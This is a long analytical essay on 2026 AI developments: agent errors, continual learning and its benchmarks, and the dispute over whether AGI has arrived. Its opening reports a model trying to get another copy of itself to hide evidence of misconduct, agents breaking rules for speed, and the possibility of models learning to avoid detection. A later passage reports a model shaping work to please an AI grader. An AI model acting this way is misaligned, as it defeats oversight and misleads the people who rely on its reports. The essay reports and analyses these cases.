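Suppose an agent at a dental practice sends a patient's records to the wrong insurer. It may have confused two similar company names, a mistake that a more capable model would probably make less often. The practice may have failed to tell it which insurer was allowed to see the records. Or the agent may have been given the rule and broken it because that was the quickest way to settle the claim. Greater ability won't necessarily prevent this last kind of failure and could make it worse, since a more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle.

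The incidents of 2026 don't all fit neatly into one of these. Breaking into a company takes considerable skill, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's configuration errors contributed to its incidents, and an agent with wrong information about where a test ends may cross the boundary without any sign that it has.

Evidence about an agent's reasoning helps to show whether it misunderstood its instructions. METR had access to the reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol produces before it answers, and OpenAI shared reports of incidents inside the company. In some of these incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

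METR nevertheless found the openness of the misconduct somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report this much, it could probably also detect something more dangerous, such as a model that systematically sought power. But if a later model misbehaves much less, it may have become more trustworthy or it may have learned to avoid detection, and METR says a test just before release can't determine which.

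OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the early evidence on its conduct is mixed. thezvi complains that the model often goes beyond the request and that its work seems designed to please an AI grader. Yet Astra scored 37.6 per cent, four times the previous best, on the part of a professional-work benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis labels alignment. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

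## Learning on the job

A new employee who sends a file to the wrong client will usually not do it again once her manager corrects her. A language model can follow the same correction for the rest of a conversation, but the next conversation starts with the same model weights as before. Unless the software around the model saved the correction, the manager has to explain it again.

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills and knowledge from experience after training, without losing earlier skills. Some people think its absence is the main reason very capable models still don't work like employees. Others expect longer context windows, good notes and broader training to provide most of the same benefits.

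### The case for six months' experience

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the argument in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce the show, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. These tasks are short and start and end with text, so they should suit a language model. He rated the results 5 out of 10 and continued to hire people.

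His explanation has three steps:

1. Employees are useful mainly because they improve. Over several months they learn what the employer wants, study their own failures and find many small efficiencies.
2. A model keeps very little of the feedback it gets. The user can rewrite its instructions, but can't coach it.
3. A model may therefore start a job better than the average person and still be less useful than someone who has been there for half a year.

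On this view, even a capable model starts each session without what it learned in earlier ones. Patel compares this to a saxophone class in which each student leaves after one mistake, and the next has to play Charlie Parker from written notes about what went wrong. Better notes wouldn't help much, because students learn the saxophone by playing, listening and adjusting.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the same gap in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He suggested that people also build up a kind of context window during the day, but that during sleep the brain works some of it into lasting memory. Models have no such phase. He thought it would take about a decade to fix this and several other weaknesses, such as poor computer use, though he said the figure was mostly intuition.

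How much less useful a model is because it doesn't improve with experience depends heavily on the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a reply to the essay that models were then losing to programmers who had only three hours for a task, a gap that six months of experience can't explain. Patel's evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one podcast and the models of mid-2025. He guessed that even if progress stopped that year, AI would eliminate some white-collar employment, but less than a quarter of it.

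### Four places to keep a lesson

Suppose a podcast host gives an AI video editor comments on two episodes a week for six months. One lesson from her comments is to cut silences, except when a guest is thinking about a hard question. The system could store that lesson in four places.

The simplest option is the context window, which would hold every transcript, edit and comment. Karpathy compares the window to working memory, and what a model learned in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel illustrated the difference to him with a rough calculation. Meta's Llama 3 model stores what it learned in 70 billion numbers and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. That leaves about 0.07 bits of storage for each token of training text. A token in the context window takes up about 320 kilobytes, or 35 million times as much. This difference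 helps explain why a model can quote the host's comment exactly and still garble a book from its training data, though more storage doesn't necessarily mean more learning.

Keeping the whole history is expensive. If each episode adds 20,000 tokens, six months of episodes come to just over a million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $10 per million input tokens, so each reading of that history would cost about $10. An agent might call the model a hundred times while editing one episode, which would cost about $1,000 before allowing for OpenAI's separate rate for text stored from an earlier call.

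Models have also tended to use very long contexts less well than short ones, though this is improving. In an OpenAI test, the model has to find the right one of eight similar items in a very long conversation. At lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8. But finding one comment is easier than working out what fifty have in common. A transcript also doesn't show how a guest looked during a silence. Video would, but it takes up far more of the context.

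When the window fills up, the harness can replace the history with a summary. This takes little compute, but whoever writes the summary has to guess which details will matter later. The summary might keep the instruction to "cut silences" but drop the exception for thoughtful guests. Patel found that Claude Code often undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. Repeated summaries make the problem worse. If each one kept 95 per cent of the useful details, about 36 per cent would be left after twenty summaries.

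A third option is to write notes and search past work. In OpenAI's Codex harness, Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search its earlier messages and tool results for anything the notes leave out. OpenAI launched this in September 2026 as an experimental setting and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. The AI editor could record the rule about silences with three scenes that illustrate it, and would only have to read what it needed. However, it won't search for a relevant comment unless it suspects one exists. It may also write down the wrong rule, and some skills are hard to write down.

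The last option is to train the model further, so that its internal numbers reflect the host's taste. The lesson then takes up no room in the context window, and the model doesn't have to look it up. This is the option closest to how a human editor learns. But the numbers that change may also support other skills, so the model might learn the host's style and get worse at writing captions. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the problem to 1989 work showing that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned earlier.

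Developers can partly prevent forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, or by discouraging changes to the numbers that matter most for old skills. They can also freeze the model and train a small set of additional numbers, perhaps a separate set for each customer, as Karpathy suggests. The 1989 result shows that forgetting is a danger, but it doesn't show how much a current model would forget under any of these methods.

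Further training also needs feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the successful ones. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". If an episode of a show has 300 cuts and the host says only that she likes it, training reinforces all 300, including the bad ones, whereas a human editor would ask which cuts she meant.

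Greenblatt regards this as a difference of degree. He argues that people also notice when something went well and adjust, but that they judge their own work better than AI systems do and learn more from each case. He thought that ordinary further training with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that no company had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

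### Tests of whether agents improve

Older memory tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval use questions about past conversations to measure recall, but an editor could recall every comment and still make bad cuts. The Hendrycks group's framework, in which GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, also tests memory separately from work. Several recent benchmarks instead measure whether an agent's work improves with experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) lists five, with tasks that range from repairing software to forecasting world events from news released in date order.

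One of these separates learning from existing ability by running each agent twice, with and without its earlier experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, calculate:

**gain = (score with experience − score without it) / (maximum score − score without it)**

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25 per cent. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The labels are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries, so remembering such quirks helps. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

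The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4 per cent. The same model with a notepad had a gain of 18.2 per cent. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, had a gain of 8.6 per cent and cost the most to run. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. These results are from June 2026 and predate Astra. Even a perfect learner starts without the knowledge, so a gain of 25 per cent doesn't mean the system learned a quarter of what a person would.

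*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did compare agents with people, using 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. Players had five or ten attempts at each game. The agents could use what they had recorded in earlier attempts, but their model weights stayed the same. The last column compares average scores in the early and late attempts.

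| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top people reached higher peak scores than any agent. But they picked the best of 21 to 30 college students separately for each game, so the top human score may combine results from twenty different students, while each agent's score is an average over three trials. The top five students were also selected for their best scores, so the average student's best score must be below 75.1. All three agents in the table therefore reached higher peak scores than a typical student, at least in text-based games.

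Keeping full records of earlier attempts clearly helped. Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points with them, but got slightly worse over time in a simpler set-up that discarded everything between attempts. It is less clear whether agents should keep raw records or lessons drawn from them. Raw records generally worked better for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, while Opus 5 reached higher scores with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. EvoTest could also do harm. After one recipe for a gem failed, it added instructions to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An AI editor could make the same mistake by turning one complaint about a silence into a permanent rule, but if it kept the original comment, it could at least check the rule against it.

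Some agents remembered what had worked but not why. When the researchers changed the characters and layouts but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 to 2.2 points per attempt, while Opus 5's fell from 4.1 to 3.5. In one game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, is closer to a job. Each of its 120 tasks has five successive assignments in one professional role. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a chip design, then diagnoses a bug, repairs it, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments when it had one chance to revise after feedback. It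 finished all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

It passed the first assignment in 86 per cent of tasks. Much of the decline after that comes from having to pass every stage, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the system gradually lost track. When the system reached the second, third, fourth and fifth assignments, it passed them 66, 69, 85 and 70 per cent of the time, respectively. Those rates don't fall steadily, although the tasks that got that far were probably easier.

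The marking is also strict. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent fails the assignment if it misses any of them. The AI grader agreed with people on 96.9 per cent of requirements. If its errors were independent, it would agree with them on all 27 only about 42 per cent of the time. The score is therefore a poor measure of learning, especially since the test doesn't include a run in which the agent's memory is wiped before each task. *Continual Learning Exam* describes such a run as the way to find out what the retained knowledge contributes.

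OpenAI's launch announcement gives no figure for how much Astra's notes improve its work. Preserved reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but people usually finish those games in minutes. The professional assignments are longer, yet Opus 5 ran for only about half an hour per task on average. None of these tests is like working for one employer for six months.

### Learning from few examples

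Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The amount of training data makes this plausible. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 50,000 times as many.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to models. A child also learns from sight, sound and touch, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random numbers. An employer also gets a model that is already trained, so she cares more about how many examples it needs to learn her particular work.

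A model sometimes needs very few examples to learn. Patel says that when he wrote essays with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, it could start making good ones. It lost this sense of his style when the session ended, because models keep what they learn in training, which is slow, but not what they learn quickly in the context window. The game results also suggest that the best agents can learn from a handful of attempts about as well as strong students, provided the agents keep their records.

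Moving lessons from the context window into the model is so attractive because a model that learned as much as a person from each experience and each calculation could end up far more capable than any employee. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while companies would soon use more than 3,000 times as many to train one model. An employer may therefore not need a model that learns as efficiently as a person. Greenblatt expects companies to automate AI research before they reach that efficiency, by giving models much more practice than any person could have.

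### Could reading replace experience?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context window. He compared a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading. He said long contexts and broad training might be enough by themselves, and would at least provide most of what is needed. He also thought there was a good chance companies would solve continual learning within a year or two.

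Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records much of what a newcomer has to learn. His objection is strong for jobs in which people rarely write down their reasons, but many jobs leave a better record than he implies. Amodei's AI editor would watch the host's old episodes, study past edits, read what viewers said and ask the staff questions. It might find the exception for thoughtful guests even if the host had never stated it.

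Broad training is a weaker substitute for learning on the job. AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel objects that people don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But the training can still be worthwhile, because a company can sell a well-rehearsed model for years before a better learner replaces it. Rehearsal mainly helps with skills that many employers need, such as using Excel, and can't teach a model what one particular host thinks about silences.

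Copies of a model could also share what they learn, while a human editor's experience mostly stays with her. If one of a thousand copies found a trick in the editing software, all of them could use it. Patel makes this point, and expects a system that learns on the job and pools the results to become enormously valuable. But what a copy learns from one host may not suit another who hates long silences, and clients may not want their unreleased footage to train an editor for their competitors.

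Patel and Amodei have both estimated when an AI editor could know its employer as well as a person would after six months. Patel gave even odds by 2032 in a 2025 essay. Amodei guessed one to three years from February 2026, and called it roughly a 50/50 hunch. In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Astra's notes could count as an early version, although OpenAI presents them as a way of preserving context.

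A host could test the disagreement by hiring a person, an AI that keeps its records, and an identical AI whose records she wipes every week. She would give all three the same comments for six months and count the corrections each needs, without knowing who edited which episode. If the AI with records did no better than the one without, Patel's doubts about notes would look justified. If it did as well as the person, Amodei would be right, at least about this job.

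A quicker test would take days. The host could give a fresh copy of the AI all the episodes, edits and comments from a human editor's first six months, then compare its work on the next episode with hers. If the AI matched the editor, reading the archive would have substituted for her experience. If it did worse, the archive might lack the important lessons, or the AI might have failed to find them. Giving the same archive to a new human editor would help show which.

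## Whether the line has been crossed, and why nobody can place it exactly

Several prominent people announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived, without a six-month trial of this kind. Others looked at the same systems and disagreed. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind most of the claims, meets some published definitions and fails others, so much of the argument is about which definition to use. But agreeing on a definition would not fully settle the question, because ability grows gradually and test results depend on how the tester runs the test.

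### The people who say yes

The most carefully argued claim that AI has reached general intelligence appeared in Nature in February, seven months before Astra. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They assume that people have general intelligence and judge machines by the same standard, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect or good at everything, since no person is.

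One objection to relying on behaviour is that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. Our concept of intelligence comes from people, whose minds we don't fully understand, whereas the engineers who built language models know they trained them to predict text. This doesn't show that a model can't do a job, but it is a better argument against using the tasks a model has done to predict how it will do on new ones. We can make that prediction about a new employee because we have met many other people.

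Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets a lower bar. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because users could ask them for an open-ended range of things, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He treats generality and skill as separate, so an early language model counts as general even though it was barely articulate, while a superhuman pocket calculator is still narrow. This definition is coherent, but it leaves out the percentile *p*, so an employer can't use it to judge how skilled a system is.

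Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has twice declared that AGI has arrived. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was already here. According to R&D World, his example was an agent that creates a billion-dollar app that is only briefly popular. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His test covers one task and requires almost no reliability, since one lucky app among thousands of failures would pass it. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) covers his second declaration, which followed Astra's release in September and included no definition of AGI. Huang was also praising a customer's product, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

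OpenAI's leaders have used several standards for AGI. Sam Altman told TIME in August that by the end of 2026 the company would have a system he would consider AGI. Mark Chen, its head of research, said it was about 80 per cent of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that no scale exists for measuring that. Altman considers inventing new things the ability closest to AGI, but the company's charter doesn't mention it. He has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports.

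Greg Brockman, who had put himself at "70 to 80%" earlier in the year, said at Astra's launch that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history rather than a test result. He notes that the first smartphone began an era even though it lacked many features of today's phones. His reading is probably the fairest, but it means nobody could check the claim in 2026.

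By November the claims had gone beyond AGI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence.

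Ethan Mollick's verdict that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI is easier to check because he set a standard of matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In one of his tests, Fable chose a research question, found the data and wrote a paper on whether cheaper registration leads people to start more companies. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. It ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

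### The people who say no

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, sets a much higher bar for AGI than Huang does, so the two could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In an October profile, Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he describes AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, and expects it within two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists what he thought was missing in April: continual learning, better memory, sounder reasoning and consistency.

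Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but his standard sets *q*, the share of tasks a system must pass, at 100 per cent. Every human employee would also fail that standard if the list of tasks were long enough.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk with examples from the physical world. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* quotes his complaint that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Someone replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Chollet's definition tries to account for this kind of prior knowledge. LeCun's examples are decisive if *T* includes physical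 work, as it did in Nilsson's employment test, but irrelevant if *T* contains only work at a computer.

Two founders of the AGI field are also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Doing a skilled person's work faster would come close to satisfying OpenAI's charter, so Goertzel evidently has a different standard. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people from far less reading.

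Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because the term has no definition stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but not to conclude that Astra falls short, since that judgement would also need a stable definition.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and found that no empirical test is generally accepted. It also had surprisingly little evidence for the comparison, and what it cited for Turing's imitation game came only from earlier GPT models.

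### Two attempts at a firm line

In late 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, listed ten tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred back to the list when Huang made his September claim. An attentive adult or a competent professional could do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Three others require work good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize.

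The list is useful because a sceptic and an optimist agreed on it, neither can quietly change it after seeing a result, and it sets *T* at ten tasks and *q* at 80 per cent. But *p* is ordinary adults for some tasks and the best writers and scientists alive for others. A system that did the seven tasks that don't require prize-winning work would still need to do one of the other three to pass. Very few people could do that, so failing doesn't show that a system is worse than a smart employee. People would also have to judge what counts as Pulitzer quality.

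The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", a single task in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The result would be fairly clear, but a model trained on so little text might fail for lack of data, and nearly everyone alive in 1911 would have failed too. A pass would be astonishing, but it would be little evidence of whether the system could run a project or deal with an angry customer.

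### Putting Astra through the schema

Astra's strongest results are in mathematics. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems. OpenAI also says Astra formalised a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that software can check every step.

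People often also credit Astra with results it didn't produce. The Navier–Stokes proof, which was still awaiting independent scrutiny in September, came from a more capable internal model. The large set of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from an unreleased model, and the Riemann proof came from Alpöge and Claude. The AGI Society is right that abilities spread over several systems don't all belong to Astra.

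The table applies seven possible standards to Astra. Some are published definitions of AGI, and others are single tests used as if they were definitions.

| Standard | Choice that decides it | Evidence | Does Astra pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can take on open-ended requests (Agüera y Arcas) | No minimum for *p* | It writes, programs, solves mathematical problems and operates a computer | Yes |
| Learns unfamiliar grid games as efficiently as people | *T* has one kind of task, and *c* allows OpenAI's memory features | 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes |
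| At least the median of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks (Google DeepMind) | *q*, which has no fixed value | Far above the median in mathematics, below the standard expected of staff at Epoch AI | No if one clear gap is enough, otherwise unsettled |
| Meets an employer's standard on every task (Epoch AI) | *p* is the standard expected of staff | 65 per cent of the requirements | No |
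| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Whether *T* includes physical work | No test covers the whole economy | Almost certainly not if it does, unproven if it doesn't |
| Matches an educated adult in all ten mental domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | *q* is 100 per cent | No published score, but lasting memory remains a weakness | Almost certainly not |
| Makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen | *T* needs a body | Astra is a model without one | No |

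The "yes" answers come from leaving *p* open or choosing a narrow *T*. Mathematics is an example of why a very high *p* can't make up for a narrow *T*. If the test consisted only of hard problems with checkable answers, Astra would beat nearly everyone alive, but Deep Blue could do the same at chess without being generally intelligent.

The "no" answers mean different things. Adding a robot body might change the coffee result without making Astra any better at thinking. Epoch's result matters more for the comparison with a smart employee because the tasks were ordinary office work.

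### One percentage point

Even a single definition can leave the verdict hanging on a tiny difference. Apart from ARC-AGI-3, the AGI Society's review lists six benchmark scores for Astra:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks for agents | 59.3% |
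| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |

Suppose we treat each benchmark as one kind of task and call a system AGI if it passes at least 80 per cent of them. Astra counts as AGI if the pass mark is 57 per cent, because it passes five of the six benchmarks, or 83 per cent, but not if the pass mark is 58 per cent, because it then passes only three. These benchmarks are a poor stand-in for human work, and the scores include no comparison with people. But better tests would have the same problem, since nobody could justify choosing one of these pass marks over the other as the threshold for general intelligence.

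This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains aren't a heap either. In the same way, if a gain of a tenth of a point never turns a system that isn't AGI into one that is, then a thousand such gains can't either, so even a system that scored 100 per cent on everything would not be AGI.

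That conclusion is absurd, so the argument doesn't show that AGI is impossible or that the word is useless. But it does make it unlikely that people could ever agree on which model was the first AGI, because companies release somewhat better models every few months. Brockman chose Astra, for example, while Agüera y Arcas chose models from years earlier.

### Is there a hidden boundary?

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the sorites argument. Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of epistemicism, the view that a vague word has an exact boundary that we can't discover. On this view, sand would become a heap at a precise number of grains, and a system would become AGI at a precise level of ability.

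According to supervaluationism, the main rival view, our use of a vague word leaves several boundaries equally acceptable. "This is a heap" is true if it holds under all of those boundaries, false if it holds under none, and neither true nor false if it holds under only some. On this view, Deep Blue is clearly not AGI, and a system that could beat every specialist at every kind of work, including physical work, clearly would be. Astra counts as AGI under some reasonable definitions but not others, so "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker chooses one.

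This second view fits AGI better. If a hidden boundary exists, something must set it, most plausibly the way people use the term. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Hendrycks and colleagues each define the term differently, and some people who declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived had no particular definition in mind. Such varied usage seems unlikely to set one exact threshold. Epistemicists can reply that usage sets boundaries in ways too complicated to trace, but the two views differ little in practice, since epistemicists also hold that nobody could find the boundary.

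People often draw a line where none exists in nature. No one becomes mature overnight, but many legal systems treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday because courts need a rule. OpenAI and Microsoft could have chosen a line for their contract in the same way. That would have been a decision about the contract's purpose, and research into intelligence could not have shown it to be the right one.

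### How the tester can change the answer

Even a definition with an exact pass mark would leave the problem of measurement. If the pass mark on ARC-AGI-3 were 90 per cent, the same model, Astra, would pass with the harness that uses OpenAI's memory features and fail with the standard one. A definition would therefore have to specify whether AGI is a property of the model alone or of the model together with its software, and most current definitions don't specify this.

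A system may also fail a test because it was given too little reasoning effort or too small a budget, or pass because it had practiced on similar tasks.

*Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) criticises OpenAI's October announcement for leaving out most of what a scientist would need to judge it, including the procedure and the failure rate. As a hypothetical example, 300 solved problems would mean a success rate of 30 per cent if the model tried 1,000, but 0.3 per cent if it tried 100,000. Either result would be valuable to mathematicians, but only a model with the higher rate would resemble a dependable colleague. Marcus concluded that the model might be a real step towards AGI or might have no generality outside fields where software can check the answers, and he was right that the announcement couldn't settle this.

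The evidence also goes out of date. By late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released newer versions of Astra and its other leading model, Sol, and Google had released Gemini Neon. By the time a thorough evaluation of Astra is finished, most of its users could easily have switched to a newer model.

### A mathematical argument that AGI is undefined

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it makes no sense to call a system AGI without saying which tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. He measures generality as an average:

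**G = the expected value of Π(τ, A; B) when τ is drawn from μ**

- **A** is the system.
- **τ** (tau) is a task.
- **μ** (mu) is the task distribution, meaning how often each task comes up.
- **B** is the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools.
- **Π** (pi) is the system's score on the task, for example from 0 to 1.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 on desk work and zero on physical work. Its G is 0.9 if all the work is desk work, but 0.72 if a fifth of it is physical. G depends on the mix of work, so neither figure is the system's true generality. This supports the schema's approach and improves on it in one respect, because G accounts for how often each task comes up, while the schema only counts tasks.

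Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. Under total variation distance, one of his two measures, a small change replaces only a small share of the tasks. If 1 per cent of the tasks change and scores run from 0 to 1, the average can't move by more than 0.01. Such a change could make a system fail only if its average was within 0.01 of the pass mark, so a system averaging 0.95 would still clear a pass mark of 0.9.

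His other measure, Wasserstein distance, allows every task to change slightly. That is more worrying, because a slight change can turn a success into a failure, as happened when an engineer enlarged visual puzzles and models failed them. Testers have to find out by experiment how often this happens to a given system.

Finally, he argues that no computer program can certify AGI without ever making a mistake, even if the definition is exact. The reasoning resembles Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a particular non-trivial property. But an employer only needs to assess one system, and she can accept a small risk of error. If the system completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of tasks of that kind.

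Majumdar therefore concludes only that claims about AGI in general are undefined. A claim that specifies the tasks and the budget can still be true, and people can gather good evidence for it.

### Have the goalposts moved?

Defenders of current AI often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Musser agrees that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, such as victories at chess and Go. Chen and colleagues consider it dogma to revise a hypothesis after every success and always predict that machines will fail at something just beyond it.

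Critics reply that they gave up earlier tests because evidence showed that the tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. People once took chess as a sign of general intelligence because, in a person, playing well seemed to require planning and judgement that would be useful elsewhere. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess without being able to do anything else.

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for the critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, says people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a solution around 2035 (quoted in thezvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof also appears to be sound. Two organisations behind Lean and its library of checked mathematics said in a joint statement that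 they have "full confidence" that it is correct (quoted in Singal, *The Strange, Dark Tale*).

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) nevertheless compares the result to Deep Blue's victory. He argues that the result depended on months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and on a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics. Few other fields have anything similar. His point about checking is strong, because a model can try a proof, learn that it fails and try again thousands of times, but nobody can check a negotiation or a management decision that way.

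His comparison with Deep Blue is weaker for the system itself, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software, edit documents and do office tasks, though unevenly. He also says that if AGI had arrived, no human mathematician would have had to guide the work. That standard is too strict, because human mathematicians regularly rely on colleagues without this showing that they lack general intelligence. By Alpöge's account, he set the direction and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

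How much the proof achieved depends partly on what people want from mathematics. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who objects that the proof doesn't answer "why?". Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which might eventually help people understand it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that a threshold has clearly been crossed, but that people still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. An employer would count all three as part of a senior researcher's job.

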